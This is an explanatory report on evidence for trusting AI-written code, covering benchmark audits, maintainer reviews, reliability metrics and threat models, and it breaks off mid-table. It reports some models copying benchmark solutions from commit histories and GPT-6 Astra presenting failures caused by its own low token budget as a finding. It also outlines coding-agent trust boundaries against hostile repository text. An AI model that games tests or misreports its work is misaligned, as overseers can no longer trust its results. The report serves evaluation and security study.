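# Assurance for AI-generated code in deployment: the evidence stakeholders need beyond benchmark results

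## What assurance means for software written by AI, and who needs it

In software engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property in a stated setting, backed by evidence that other people can check. The property may be that a payment service never charges a card twice, or that a hospital's scheduling program shows patient records only to staff. Engineers sought this confidence long before AI models could program. Models now write a large part of new code, often with little human direction, and the people who merge, buy, run or insure that code have to decide what evidence to accept.

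### How code reaches users

A software project keeps its source code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change to them. A programmer saves a change as a commit. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, each commit has a unique ID that ties it to what changed, when, and who changed it. To add commits to the shared version, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer (someone with authority over the codebase) can review, merge or reject. This usually triggers continuous integration, in which a server builds the program by turning the source files and the outside packages they rely on into something a machine can run. The server then runs the test suite, a set of small programs that call parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Finally, the team deploys a release, the exact version that users get, with its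 dependencies and configuration. A different setting or a newer outside package can change how the software behaves even if the source stays the same, so confidence in one release does not automatically carry over to the next.

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, with limited human direction. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. A program on the developer's machine sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies either with a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, or with a closing message that contains no tool request, which ends the loop. After a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The model may run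 the project's tests along the way, but the loop itself doesn't check that the code is correct, so the closing message alone shows only that the model has stopped.

More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual account of its own activity data. Those drafts accounted for 110 million pull requests that month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts only drafts from agents it can detect, so the figure is a minimum, and that it does not count lines of code. A pull request that is opened may also never be merged. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that counts of activity don't measure the quality of the software.

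Other measures give quite different shares. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, all subject to engineers' approval. In a Sonar survey, 1,149 technology professionals estimated an average of 42% for 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported both figures and concluded that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. AI World (2026) found that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in one million repositories of critical open-source software in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. Agents may therefore be spreading more slowly in software that many other products depend on than on GitHub as a whole, though the two counts use different methods.

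### What a claim of assurance contains

The international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that names a property of the system and the limits within which that property must stay. The claim also states the conditions under which it applies, how long it applies, and how much uncertainty remains about all of this.

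Suppose a clinic runs a booking service that an agent largely wrote. One claim about it could be that release 3.4.1, on the clinic's own servers and with the supplier's configuration, does not show one patient's record to another logged-in patient for as long as the release is in use. "The service is secure" is not a claim in this sense, because nobody could say what would make it false. Test results, inspections, simulations and audits can all be evidence for a claim, but an argument has to connect them to it. For example, if the evidence is a log of 400 successful access tests, someone still has to explain why those tests cover the routes by which a record can leave the server. An assurance case is the written argument that links the claims to the evidence, and a later section works through one.

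The standard excludes services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, which include much of the software on the web. A team that releases every day has to either renew the claim every day or make it about a specific release and state which later changes would invalidate it.

A benchmark uses a grading rule to score a model on a fixed set of tasks, whereas assurance concerns the software that the team shipped. The model behind the booking service may solve 95% of a benchmark's tasks and still have left a vulnerability in the one function that checks who is asking for a record. Nobody can learn that from the score, even if the benchmark has none of the flaws that the next section describes. The release also contains settings, outside packages and human edits that the benchmark never tested.

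### Who decides what

One release faces many decisions, and the evidence that settles one of them can be useless for another. The table gives the main ones.

| Who decides | Decision | Question to answer | Evidence that would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainer | Merge, send back or reject a pull request | Does the change do what its description promises, and can anyone explain how? | The changed lines, test results for that exact commit, a note of the tools used, the submitter's own explanation |
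| Buyer | Sign, renew or decline a contract | Does this release meet our requirements in our setting? | An assurance case for the release, with test and audit reports that the buyer's staff can inspect |
| Security officer | Let the release onto company systems or hold it back | What could an attacker with stated abilities do to it? | A threat model, results of attack tests, a list of dependencies checked against known vulnerabilities |
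| Operator | Deploy, roll back or switch off | Is the running version the one the team tested, and is it behaving within its limits? | A signed build record that matches the release, monitoring data, a rehearsed rollback |
| Regulator | Permit, restrict or withdraw the product | Does it meet the legal requirements, and who answers for it? | Records of the development process, conformity assessments, incident reports |
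| Insurer | Offer cover, and on what terms | How often will it fail, at what cost, and could many customers fail at once? | Loss history, the models and dependencies that customers share, contracts that allocate liability |
| Affected user | Use the service, avoid it or contest an outcome | Can it harm me, and who will put that right? | A plain statement of what the software does and its limits, published audit findings, a working complaints route |
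| Incident investigator | Name the cause and the repair | Which change failed, under what conditions, and why did no check stop it? | Logs, the exact release, commit history, records of agent sessions, reviews and tests |

The maintainer sees the code but usually reviews one change at a time, so a merge is weak evidence about the whole release, which is what the buyer and the operator care about. Buyers can ask for interim reports as well as a final document. Under the standard, suppliers may report on an assurance case at agreed points in a project, and buyers can use these reports to follow progress before there is anything to sign off. The affected user has the least access of anyone in the table and mostly depends on what the others demanded.

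Security officers seem to lack the evidence they need. *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a third of security leaders still rely on manual review of code before launch. The article is tagged with Salt Security, a vendor that stands to gain from this worry, so the "nearly all" claim deserves less weight. The finding about manual review is more useful, because manual review is the first check to come under strain as the volume of code grows.

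### Can people still read it all?

In August 2026 the Computing Community Consortium, a committee of the US Computing Research Association, published *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on building software with AI. The participants came mostly from universities, with a few from companies such as Microsoft, Intel and Atlassian. *Beyond Code* concludes that AI now generates more code than people can audit. Reviewers of very large pull requests tire and come to trust the machine's output too readily, so they miss the subtler faults. Measuring test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, does not solve this problem, because an agent can write a large test suite that raises coverage while confirming the wrong behaviour.

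This is expert judgement. Burns and colleagues call traditional human auditing "an impossibility", and they write that missed faults are already causing security breaches, without naming one. There is firmer evidence for a milder claim, that AI agents make review slower. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding became more productive, but output did not rise to match, because review had become the bottleneck. People at these firms kept reviewing even though it took longer. However, all the data came from one engineering analytics platform, and firms that measure their engineers this closely may also review more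 carefully than most. A team under the same pressure can instead review less, which a later section discusses.

AI World found that maintainers rejected a smaller share of pull requests as agents spread, and takes this as a sign that the contributions are not necessarily worse. That may be right, but the rejection rate would also fall if tired reviewers approved changes without careful checks, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

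The workshop's other finding is about how well teams understand the code they already have. When a programmer writes a function, the reasons for its design usually survive, if only in that programmer's memory. Burns and colleagues argue that when an agent generates the function, those reasons are lost and teams build up "cognitive debt", meaning they own working code that nobody on staff could safely change by hand. Bolin's account of Codex shows one way the reasons can be lost. When a session grows too long for the model, the software replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute, part of which is encrypted so the user cannot read it. A team that wants to know later why the agent chose one design over another, as incident investigators especially will, has to save the reasons during the work.

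### Does the origin of code matter?

Many experienced programmers think AI-written code needs only the checks that any code should get. The best-known argument over this was among developers of Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most servers. In January 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Oracle, wanted separate treatment for contributions from language models and called it naive to regard the models as just another tool. Red Hot Cyber's *Linus Torvalds on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, bluntly rejected this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, he argued that people who submit bad code will not read a policy or label their work honestly, so a special rule would bind only careful contributors. Another of his reasons was that the kernel already holds millions of lines of computer-generated code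 in the headers of one graphics driver. Torvalds did want developers to document their AI tools, but heise online's *Linux* reported that he wanted the same for a simple find-and-replace script.

Hall (2026) argues in *AI code quality* that people who blame every outage on a language model miss the mechanism that caused it and needs fixing. In October 2025, for example, a fault at Amazon's cloud service spread widely after two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database service. The published cause was a defect in automation, and AI-written code had no part in it.

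The kernel's eventual policy mostly follows Torvalds's view but keeps some of Stoakes's caution. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires work with AI tools to follow the standard development process. A human must sign off on every contribution and is responsible for any bugs in it, while the AI tool gets only an "Assisted-by" tag. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) adds that the maintainers do not welcome purely machine-generated patches. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* let each maintainer treat such a patch like any other, demand extra testing, or refuse it outright.

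Torvalds's side seems right that code should meet the same standard whether a person or an AI wrote it. A leaked record harms the patient either way, and the claim about release 3.4.1 is the same. The code's origin still matters because it can change how strongly the ordinary evidence supports that claim.

Volume is the clearest case, because a maintainer's approval is weaker evidence when the maintainer had forty other changes to read that day. Agents' pull requests are also somewhat broader. GitHub found that 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests with no detected agent. High volume is not unique to AI, however. A company that hired a thousand programmers in a month would have the same problem, while a team that merges two agent-written changes a week would not.

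Checks catch fewer faults when they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a model writes a function that then goes through a review and a set of tests, each of which misses one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If the misses have correlation ρ, the chance of a fault getting past both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the chance that either check misses it. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, that is 5.5%, and with ρ at 1 the second check adds nothing. Using the same model for every job raises ρ if it misreads the request the same way each time. Burns and colleagues call this model monoculture and suggest using different models to write code and to attack it, though they don't estimate how much different models' mistakes differ. A popular model can also put the same flaw into thousands of products, and an insurer who covers many of them would face the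 claims together. Some AI providers now promise to cover customers' intellectual-property claims over generated code, which shifts the cost of a copyright dispute but provides no evidence that the code works.

The last difference is that the code has no human author. Much of ordinary review depends on being able to ask someone why the code is the way it is, and kernel maintainers may now require submitters to explain a patch in enough detail to show that they understand it. If the submitter can do that, and someone else wrote the tests, a small agent-written change needs little beyond the usual checks. A forty-file change that nobody can explain needs much more, as it would if a person had written it and then left the company.

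## How to read a benchmark score before relying on it

Companies that sell coding tools often back them with a benchmark score. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as the standard measure of progress for two years, and the trade press reported the scores as proof that models were ready for business use. The score is the share of the benchmark's tasks that a model solved. It helps predict how the model will do in a particular deployment only if the tasks are sound, the model had not already seen the answers, and passing the tests is roughly equivalent to satisfying the code's maintainers. The tasks must also resemble the buyer's work, and the model must succeed on nearly every run, since users will rarely run it several times and pick the best result.

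### How a SWE-bench task works

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark's makers build and grade a task:

1. They pick an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved, along with the pull request that resolved it.
2. They restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
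3. They attach two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once someone has fixed the issue. The other passes both before and after the fix, which exposes damage to features that already worked.
4. The model receives the issue's text and the old code, but not the tests, and writes a patch, meaning a set of changed lines.
5. A program applies the patch and runs both sets of tests. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

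One task comes from an issue reported in Django, a framework for building websites. The login function queried the database even when it had received no username. The developers fixed it with two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or the password is missing.

A task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test, so it matters whether a vendor's percentage counts solved tasks or passed tests. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task. On one of the failed tasks, the patch passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but neither of the two tests for the fix. Five tasks from one project can't show how good the agent is, especially since it wasn't allowed to run tests, but they show how much the two percentages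 can differ.

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI later built the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Scores also depend on the agent program around the model, which supplies its tools and instructions. For this reason, CAIS runs every model in the same simple program, but developers often report results from their own programs. Jiang and colleagues gave one Claude model the same ten problems with two sets of instructions, and it scored 0.99 with one set and 0.79 with the other. Different results on just two problems could explain that gap, but a buyer should still ask whether the product runs the model the way the test did.

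### Are the tasks sound?

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and another team checked every flaw they flagged. The audit found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person.

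In 35.5% of the audited problems, a patch passed the tests only if it matched details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't contain that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, takes its description from a single bug report and its tests from a pull request that fixed three bugs. A further 5.1% had other faults.

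The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems that this audit covered, not to the other 362. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, so differences between models near or above that level are weak evidence of a difference in skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it audited that benchmark too, after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 tasks and flagged 286 of them. Agents with access to the repository then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.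 Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

Some of the flaws were familiar: overly strict tests, and descriptions that omitted something the tests required. Other descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, the agents in 4.1%. Anyone relying on a score for assurance should worry about this flaw most, because it makes models look better than they are, while the others mostly make them look worse. (A later section returns to weak tests, which also let faulty fixes into real projects.)

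These figures make the 80.3% hard to take at face value. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks have no serious flaw, and an incomplete fix can pass another 9.4%. A model that passed all of these would score only 75.3%, so at least five points of the 80.3% must come from tasks where the tests or the description obstruct a correct solution. By the agents' count, the figure is at least 3.6 points. The model might have passed those tasks by guessing the right function name or inferring it from the project's conventions, but it might also have seen the answer before.

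A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The engineers' figure includes tasks with lax tests, which are solvable. Without those tasks, it falls to about 25%, so the two audits roughly agree. The participant reported the problems to the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

### Had the model seen the answers?

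GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login function, including the exact new condition, when given a short piece of the issue's text. The issue and the fix had been public for years on the web, where AI companies collect training data.

OpenAI found this by using one model to question others. GPT-5 received each task's description and reference fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Where the signs of leakage were strong, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected. The evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

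There are signs that it added some. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". Ganhotra also cites 2024 research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming problems. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least like their training data.

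SWE-Bench Pro seemed cleaner at first because no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word in OpenAI's February checks. But models can also find answers during the test, which filtering the training data would not prevent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

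Points earned this way do not carry over to private software, such as a clinic's booking service, because the fixes for its future bugs have not been published. A buyer with its own codebase can avoid much of the problem by building a small SWE-bench-style test from issues its developers have already closed. This works only if the repository has never been public and the agent cannot access the later commits.

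### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of what maintainers think of patches that pass a benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons.

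Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%, meaning half the rate for the human patches. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes it by design.

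The maintainers' merge rate was 35 percentage points below the automated test score before the adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. Roughly half of the patches that passed every test would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected many of these for poor code quality, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A standard 95% interval around the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw merge rate of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62% after adjustment. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones.

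METR lists other limits. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would revise after reading the reviewer's comments. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than scores, and that evidence disappeared when it counted only the leading model at each point.

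OpenAI found flawed tests in more than half of the hard problems it audited. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Both findings can be true, because a patch that fails a flawed test may also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and came from three projects. But as models improve and make fewer real mistakes, flawed tasks account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

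### Is the work similar?

A high SWE-bench score is weak evidence of how well an agent can design a database, choose outside packages or decide which users can see which data, all of which it must do to build a booking service from scratch. The human-written patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, in large, well-known Python projects with extensive tests.

Indexes that combine many benchmarks can hide even more. The research group Epoch AI merges benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company that bought Astra to write code because it topped the index would have chosen the model with the lower software engineering score.

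Epoch has also graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each piece of work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token budget (a limit on output length) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models under test. Such work can look finished to a reader who doesn't check the setup.

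Only part of this evidence is about code. Epoch's tasks included graphic design and research planning, and models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number of tasks at only 11 in October, so one or two could move a model's average by several points. Still, topping the index did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work to the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

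SWE-bench also hardly measures security, since its tests check whether a feature works. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reported that models now write code with near-perfect syntax that still contains vulnerabilities. The figures come from Veracode, which gives models ordinary programming tasks that don't mention security and checks the results for known types of flaw. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the average pass rate across more than 100 models was 56% in July 2026. In October, Veracode (2026) put it at 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

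Pass rates vary widely between types of flaw, which an average doesn't show. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, broke the October results down. Models passed 87.4% of the time on cryptography and 83.7% on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Both figures had barely changed since July. On cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, the pass rate rose from 15% to 18%. Most of the overall gain must therefore have come from log injection, where an attacker plants false entries in a system's records. For a booking service with web pages, the 18% pass rate on cross-site scripting matters more than the 62% average.

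Veracode benefits when buyers distrust AI-written code because it sells code scanning and automated repair, both listed in the product menu on its page *We Asked 100+ AI Models to Write Code*. Vonk notes that Veracode doesn't give the number of tasks it used in either its blog post or its press release, which makes a change of a few points hard to interpret. The October round covered only 18 models, so some of the rise since July may reflect which models Veracode tested. The results also describe model output before any review or scan, and a team that tells its agent to follow security rules may get better code.

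### Once, or every time?

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k runs succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. If p is 0.9 and k is 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. A team that can check every attempt and keep the best one may care about pass@k, but a hospital that lets an agent change its software every night needs to know pass^k, because every run has to succeed.

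Researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from repeated runs. If c of n runs are correct, pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A model that gets five of six runs right has a single-try score of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success, but its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failures.

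*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to answer each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
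| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer has to be right. If Fable 5.2's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 34% of the time. It does much better because its errors cluster on certain questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. A user with no other way to check the answer would not find those errors by running the model again.

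These percentages do not apply to coding. Most of the questions include an image, the models had no tools, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed. A coding agent can run tests and correct some of its mistakes. But a vendor's single-try score leaves the same gap in the evidence. A later section shows how many failure-free runs a reliability claim needs.

Jiang and colleagues warn that pass@k becomes meaningless when evaluators count the tests within one run as separate runs. By that method, an agent that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976 and an agent that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0, although each passed 40% of its tests and neither solved its task. Their demonstration uses simulated data and their own test software, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is on public leaderboards. Their proposed replacement, reliability@k, counts whole runs correctly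 but still requires only one success in k runs, so its name is misleading.

### What benchmarks are good for, and the case for an audit trail

Benchmarks remain the cheapest way to compare models. A computer can grade thousands of patches overnight by the same rule, while METR had to pay maintainers to read 296. METR says its results don't mean people should stop using benchmarks to compare models. It makes sense for a company choosing a model to draw up a shortlist from scores on relevant tasks and then try the candidates on its own code.

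Small differences in score should not decide the shortlist. A score of 80% on 731 tasks has a margin of sampling error of about 3 points either way, not counting any error from broken tasks or leaked answers.

Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes scores follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what its makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part. OpenAI's audits fall short because the company published its findings without identifying the broken tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate scores.

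The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them. Even public benchmarks often come with too little information. In October 2026, Epoch announced that it had found one benchmark sound and three flawed, and that it lacked the information to judge four others.

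Publishing an audit trail could put details of the hidden tests into training data and spoil the benchmark further. Benchmark makers can limit this risk by keeping most tasks private, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544 questions, and letting an outside auditor inspect them. With these safeguards, Ganhotra's proposal seems worth adopting because it would let a buyer work out how far to trust a score.

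### Questions for a vendor who quotes a score

- Which model version, agent program and settings produced the score, and will we get the same ones?
- Who ran the test, and can we see the patches and the logs?
- Does the percentage count whole tasks or individual tests?
- Has anyone outside your company audited the benchmark? What is your score without the tasks that the audit found broken?
- Were the tasks or their solutions public before you trained the model? Could the agent reach the internet or later commits during the test?
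- Is this the score for one attempt or for the best of several? On what share of tasks did every attempt succeed?
- How many of the passing patches would an experienced maintainer merge without changes?
- How many of the tasks use our programming language, involve changes as large as ours, or build something new?
- What is the pass rate for each type of security flaw, and which of those flaws could occur in our product?
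- Will you run the agent on 20 closed issues from our private repository while our engineers watch?
- What evidence do you have about the release we would be running, as opposed to the model that wrote it?

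## Stating the claim and disclosing the threat model

Nobody can check the claim "The service is secure" as it stands. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, note that customers would probably all give different answers if asked what "secure" means. A checkable claim names the release, the property, the setting and the period.

Multer is a library that receives uploaded files for websites built on Express, a popular JavaScript web framework. A team that uses it could claim that multer 2.1.0, when saving files to disk on the team's public web server, does not let a visitor fill that disk. The claim would cover the period from the day of deployment until the team changes the version or the storage settings.

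Express' *February 2026 Security Releases* (2026) announced that multer 2.1.0 fixed a flaw that let clients exhaust a server's resources by dropping their connections during an upload. *June 2026 Security Releases* (Gascon, 2026) reported that every version 2 release before 2.2.0 still left partial files behind after some aborted uploads, and that an attacker could use them to fill the disk. The claim about 2.1.0 had therefore been false from the start, although nobody published the reason until June. The claim should also state the storage setting, because teams that didn't use multer's disk storage were never exposed to this second flaw.

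The period a claim covers is the part teams most easily forget. What people knew about version 2.1.0 changed between February and June, even though its code did not. A team can give its claim an end date or list the events that would reopen the claim, such as a new security notice for a dependency.

The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for curl, a widely used data transfer tool, sets limits of this kind. The maintainers consider only releases secure, not the code in the repository between releases. They guarantee security only for applications that use curl's functions as documented. If a minor flaw affects only releases more than three years old, they close the report without action.

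### The parts of a threat model

Whether a visitor can fill the disk depends on what the visitor is able to do, and the threat model records that. Suppose a coding agent wrote the library through which the clinic's patients upload referral letters. A short threat model for it could look like this:

| Part | What it states | Entry for the upload library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | What needs protection | Patients' letters, and free space on the server's disk |
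| Adversaries | Who might attack, and with what abilities | Anyone on the internet, sending files with any name and content, but without a staff password |
| Trust boundaries | Where material from untrusted people reaches code that acts on it | The point where the library starts to read a request |
| Assumptions | Conditions the claim depends on | The clinic keeps the operating system updated, and another server rejects files over 50 MB before they reach the library |
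| Exclusions | Threats the evidence does not address | Clients that disconnect before an upload ends |

Two systems that defend against the same attack can make very different assumptions about the adversary. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) confines coding agents against an adversary who controls the model, the agent program and all the code the agent writes, and who can plant files in the project before the session starts. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also protects coding agents, but it assumes that the agent program works as intended and that the AI provider is honest. A buyer worried about a compromised agent program would need the first system. But *Names Are Not Objects* lists the person who answers approval requests as trusted, so its results don't cover a company where that person approves everything unread.

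*Express.js Security Audit 2024* (Chan, Korczynski and Korczynski, 2024) sorts people by how far the Express framework should trust them. The developer who builds a website gets the highest level of trust, the server's administrator gets a high level, and the website's visitors get none. A flaw that only the developer can trigger is not a vulnerability in Express. Express is responsible if a visitor's request can bring the site down before the developer's own code can check it.

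The same audit considers only attackers who act after deployment and excludes those who act during development, although it mentions recent attacks by contributors who submitted malicious pull requests. That exclusion matters to buyers of agent-written software because most of the threats that AI authorship adds arise during development.

### How one excluded attacker changes a clean test result

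Suppose the clinic's team sends the upload library 10,000 files, some with hostile names and some that are too large. The library never writes outside its folder or leaves a stray file on the disk. The team reports this good result as evidence that visitors cannot fill the disk.

All those test connections stayed open until the upload ended, because the threat model excludes clients that disconnect early. The 10,000 passes therefore support a claim only about completed uploads. If the library keeps a partial file of up to 50 MB each time a client disconnects, and the server has 100 GB free, about 2,000 abandoned uploads will fill it. Patients with a bad phone signal could accidentally do that over a few months.

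The team can narrow the claim to completed uploads, or remove the exclusion and test dropped connections. In multer's case, Gascon reports, the cleanup code ran on some error conditions but not others, so a tester would need to interrupt the upload at many points and in different ways.

Exclusions can be reasonable. The curl maintainers don't usually treat a transfer that never ends as a security problem, because transfers also stall when there is no attack, and every application needs to handle that. But the application's developer has to know that this work is left to them.

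A threat can go unexamined when several components each exclude it from their threat models. Express runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript on servers. According to Node.js' *SECURITY.md*, the project trusts all the code it is asked to run, including every package the developer installs, so it never counts a malicious package as a vulnerability in Node.js. The Express audit left out attackers who act during development. If the clinic's supplier also assumes that none of its packages is malicious, nobody in the chain has looked for one that is. The Node.js project tells developers to account for threats outside its own model when they build applications.

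Copying another project's threat model can also leave gaps. When Express developers proposed a threat model adapted from the one for Node.js, a reviewer in the discussion of Express' *Add a Threat Model* wanted to start again from the problems people had reported in Express, since a library and the program that runs it face different threats. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, recommends that every project build a threat model and notes that AI models are good at drafting and criticising them. But if the same AI model writes the code and drafts the threat model, it may overlook the same attacker in both, so someone else should at least decide which threats to exclude.

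### What AI authorship adds to the list

A coding agent reads a lot of text that outsiders can write, and it can act on that text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) places only the user's request, the developer's system prompt, and the user's private settings inside the trust boundary. It treats command output and everything from the repository as untrusted. Even the project's own configuration files, which programmers are used to trusting, are untrusted because any contributor can change them.

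The table lists five threats that a threat model for agent-written code should address.

| Threat | What to list | Evidence that answers it |
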